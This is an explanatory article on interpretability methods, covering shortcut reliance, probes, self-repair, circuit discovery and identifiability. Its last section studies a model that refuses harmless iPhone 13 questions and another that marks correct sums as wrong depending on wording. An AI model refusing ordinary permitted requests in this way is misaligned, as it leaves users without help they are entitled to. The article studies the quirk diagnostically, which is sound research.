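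Although the rankings agreed fairly well overall and mostly matched on the worst models, they often disagreed about the best. A developer who chose the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could therefore end up with one that relied 23% more on shortcuts on average.

One likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best dataset for revealing shortcuts. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting made SearchQA and NaturalQuestions poor tests.

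Their measure of reliance is also limited because it covers only known shortcuts, and because questions that a shortcut can't answer may be harder for other reasons.

### What a probe can show

Since behaviour can be ambiguous, researchers also look inside the network. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new examples, the activity contains information about that feature. But the network may produce its output without using this information, as the Dominoes networks did when they scored 0% before last-layer retraining.

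A probe may also succeed partly by building the feature itself out of more general detectors. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this in Dominoes by using the networks trained only on the top halves as a comparison.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Suppose two neurons can each be on or off, and a feature is present when exactly one of them is on. A probe that only adds up weighted activity can't tell whether the feature is present, but a later layer of the network could. To test whether the network relies on the feature, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

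### When another part takes over

The simplest such change is to remove a part of the network, but this can understate how much the part normally contributes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled important attention heads in a language model, other heads increased their contributions. They named this the *Hydra effect*, which is a form of *self-repair*.

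Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the correct answer's logit lead. When researchers remove it, backup heads add 2 more than usual, so the lead falls by only 1. The researchers might conclude that the head adds 1, although it adds 3 in the intact model. They could find the missing 2 by holding the backup heads at their normal activity or by removing them as well.

Self-repair can also lead researchers to the opposite error. If removing a part leaves the answer unchanged, the network has another way to produce it, but the intact network may not have been using that way.

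The result of removing part of a network can also depend on how researchers remove it. They can set the part's activity to zero, replace it with an average, or replace it with activity from another input. A result that appears with only one of these methods may come from the method rather than the model.

### Different circuits, same computation

Researchers can use software to search for a whole circuit instead of testing one part at a time. The software treats the model as a network of connected components, such as attention heads, and removes connections that make little difference to the output. The remaining connections form the circuit. Researchers often assume that two circuits with different connections represent two mechanisms.

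Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with a copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed by other words and then A B C, the model has to predict D. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then searched for a circuit three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

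The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which suggested that the models copied the two kinds of word differently. To check, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on words from that condition and by 73.3 points on words from the others, so the seemingly specialised connections helped almost equally with both.

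Repeating the search gave different circuits even under the same condition. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet the three circuits worked almost equally well on one another's data. Makou and colleagues call such misleading differences *phantom specialization*.

The test also depended on removing individual connections. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any one of them. Under that looser test, some circuits' accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher, which hid the differences between them. The study covers only one simple task and fairly small models, but it shows that a different circuit diagram is not enough evidence of a different mechanism.

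### One circuit, several mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite mistake and combine two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by searching on a mixture of two tasks. One was addition. The other was remembering which object was in which box. They measured how well a circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour by its *faithfulness*:

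faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is the correct answer's logit lead over a particular wrong answer. The three versions of m are for the circuit alone, the model with the circuit's components disabled, and the full model. A circuit that fully reproduces the model's lead scores 1, and one that does no better than the disabled model scores 0. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

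| Data used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found separately for the addition and box tasks each worked poorly on the other task, so the two tasks probably use different mechanisms. Yet the mixed data produced a single circuit that did well on both. It shared about 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

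Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made versions of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and tested whether a circuit from one version worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for the first object but only 0.27 for the eighth.

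The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. The 86 one-way results are weaker evidence. Makou and colleagues also found uneven transfer. In their largest model, circuits from rare words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rare ones. They say this is because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the common-word circuits' connections, and they still conclude that the model copies both kinds of word in the same way.

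Rai and colleagues' software measures which connections matter for each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and then finds a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proof of separate mechanisms.

### Is there a single right explanation?

These results raise the question of whether circuits are *identifiable*, meaning that the available evidence is enough to single out one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to check every candidate. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, the study found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal activity. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

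A network could compute XOR of two inputs in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check whether only the first is true or only the second is. Both methods give the same output for all four combinations of inputs, so behaviour can't distinguish them. Internal activity might, but only if it matches the intermediate steps of one method and not the other.

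Researchers disagree about how much of the variation between circuits reflects real differences in a model. Makou and colleagues think that their searches sampled from many interchangeable circuits. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for individual prompts fall into recurring families, which suggests that some of the variation is real. Both could be right, because Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were, while Franco and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt.

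Non-identifiability is a serious problem for describing exactly how a network computes an answer, but it matters less for determining whether the network relies on a shortcut. For example, researchers can conclude that a network uses the background to classify birds without knowing which valid circuit is the true one, as long as they check that all the valid circuits use the background.

### A procedure for testing a claim

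No single test is enough, but several together can rule out most of the alternatives. A researcher who wants to know which mechanism is behind a behaviour could take these steps:

1. **Name the rival mechanisms.** Write down what each would predict, including at least one rule besides the two obvious ones. This rules nothing out yet, but it shows which existing results fit every rival and so can't decide between them.
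2. **Build conflict examples.** Make matched pairs that differ in one respect, and run each prompt many times. This can rule out the claim that one mechanism determines every answer. It can't show that the losing mechanism is absent.
3. **Vary the strength of each feature, and sort the results by type of input.** This can separate a balance from a division. If changing both features makes no difference, the researcher should look for a third rule.
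4. **Intervene inside the network.** Change the activity that carries one feature and leave the prompt alone. If the answer changes as predicted, this rules out the claim that the network merely contains the feature without using it. If nothing changes, check for self-repair before concluding that the feature doesn't matter. If the method produces a circuit, repeat the search and test each circuit on the other inputs.
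5. **Repeat the tests over seeds, checkpoints and sizes.** This can rule out the possibility that the result is peculiar to one model. A developer who only wants to know about one released model can skip this step, but must then limit the claim to that model.

### Does a refusal follow meaning or wording?

Claims about a language model's dispositions, such as its tendency to refuse certain requests, need the same treatment. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 refused many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Its training data contained several examples in which an assistant refused to give technical details of this phone. The phone wasn't too new for the model to know about, since it came out in 2021 and the underlying model's training data extended to December 2023.

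The intended lesson may have been to refuse requests for confidential information, but the model could instead have learned to refuse when a request contains the words "iPhone 13". It could also have learned both rules, so that either is enough to cause a refusal. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Request | Meaning only | Wording only | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential details of the iPhone 13 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
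| Harmless question about the iPhone 13 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Confidential details of another product | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Harmless question about another product | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The refusals that Murray and colleagues report belong in the second row. They rule out the explanation that only meaning matters, but fit the other two. Questions like those in the third row would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

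In answering questions about inventions, the models that learned to reject fewer true inventions still rejected more than 90% of false ones, so they must have been responding to something besides the form that the questions shared.

The next step is to vary the wording. In the iPhone example, researchers could ask about the iPhone 12 or about "Apple's main phone from 2021". Murray and colleagues did something similar with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often labelled simple, correct sums as wrong. They asked it about one true sum in many different wordings, 20 times each.

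| Question | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is 2+5=7? (just checking) | 85% |

These questions mean almost the same thing, so the wording clearly affected the answers, but the researchers found no simple rule about wording that explained the results. Most versions got "No" either every time or never, so an average across all versions would describe very few of them. Not every "No" is an error, because one version asked whether 2+5≠7, and "No" is the correct answer to that.

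Haiku's replies are also weak evidence that it recognised the correct answer. In one reply, it called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognised the sum as right, but it could have copied the sum from the question. Asking "What is 5+8?" would be a better test.

Murray and colleagues' evidence comes from the models' outputs and training data, so the iPhone case still needs a test inside the model. Researchers could ask Tülu 3 about a phone it discusses freely and record its internal activity at the phone's name. They could then ask the same question about the iPhone 13, replacing the activity at "iPhone 13" with the recorded activity. If the refusals stopped, they must have depended on how the model processed the name.

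Changing the training data can show where a behaviour came from. Tülu 3 tends to end two-part maths solutions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. When researchers removed the phrase from the data, the resulting models never used it on such problems. This shows that the habit came from those examples and not from pretraining, but it doesn't show which parts of the model produce it.

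Finally, the result may change with the version of the model and the setting. Murray and colleagues tracked three quirks across versions of Tülu 3 released from three stages of post-training. The quirks sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker from one stage to the next, but none disappeared. Increasing the model's size did not remove such quirks either.

Adding earlier exchanges before the question also made Tülu 3 reject fewer true inventions, even when those exchanges were examples of rejecting an invention. A test that starts with an empty conversation may therefore overstate how often a quirk appears in ordinary use.

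Present evidence shows that the released Tülu 3 model refuses some questions about the iPhone 13 for reasons other than confidentiality. It doesn't rule out that the model has a mechanism for recognising confidential requests, or show that another training run on the same data would produce the same refusals.
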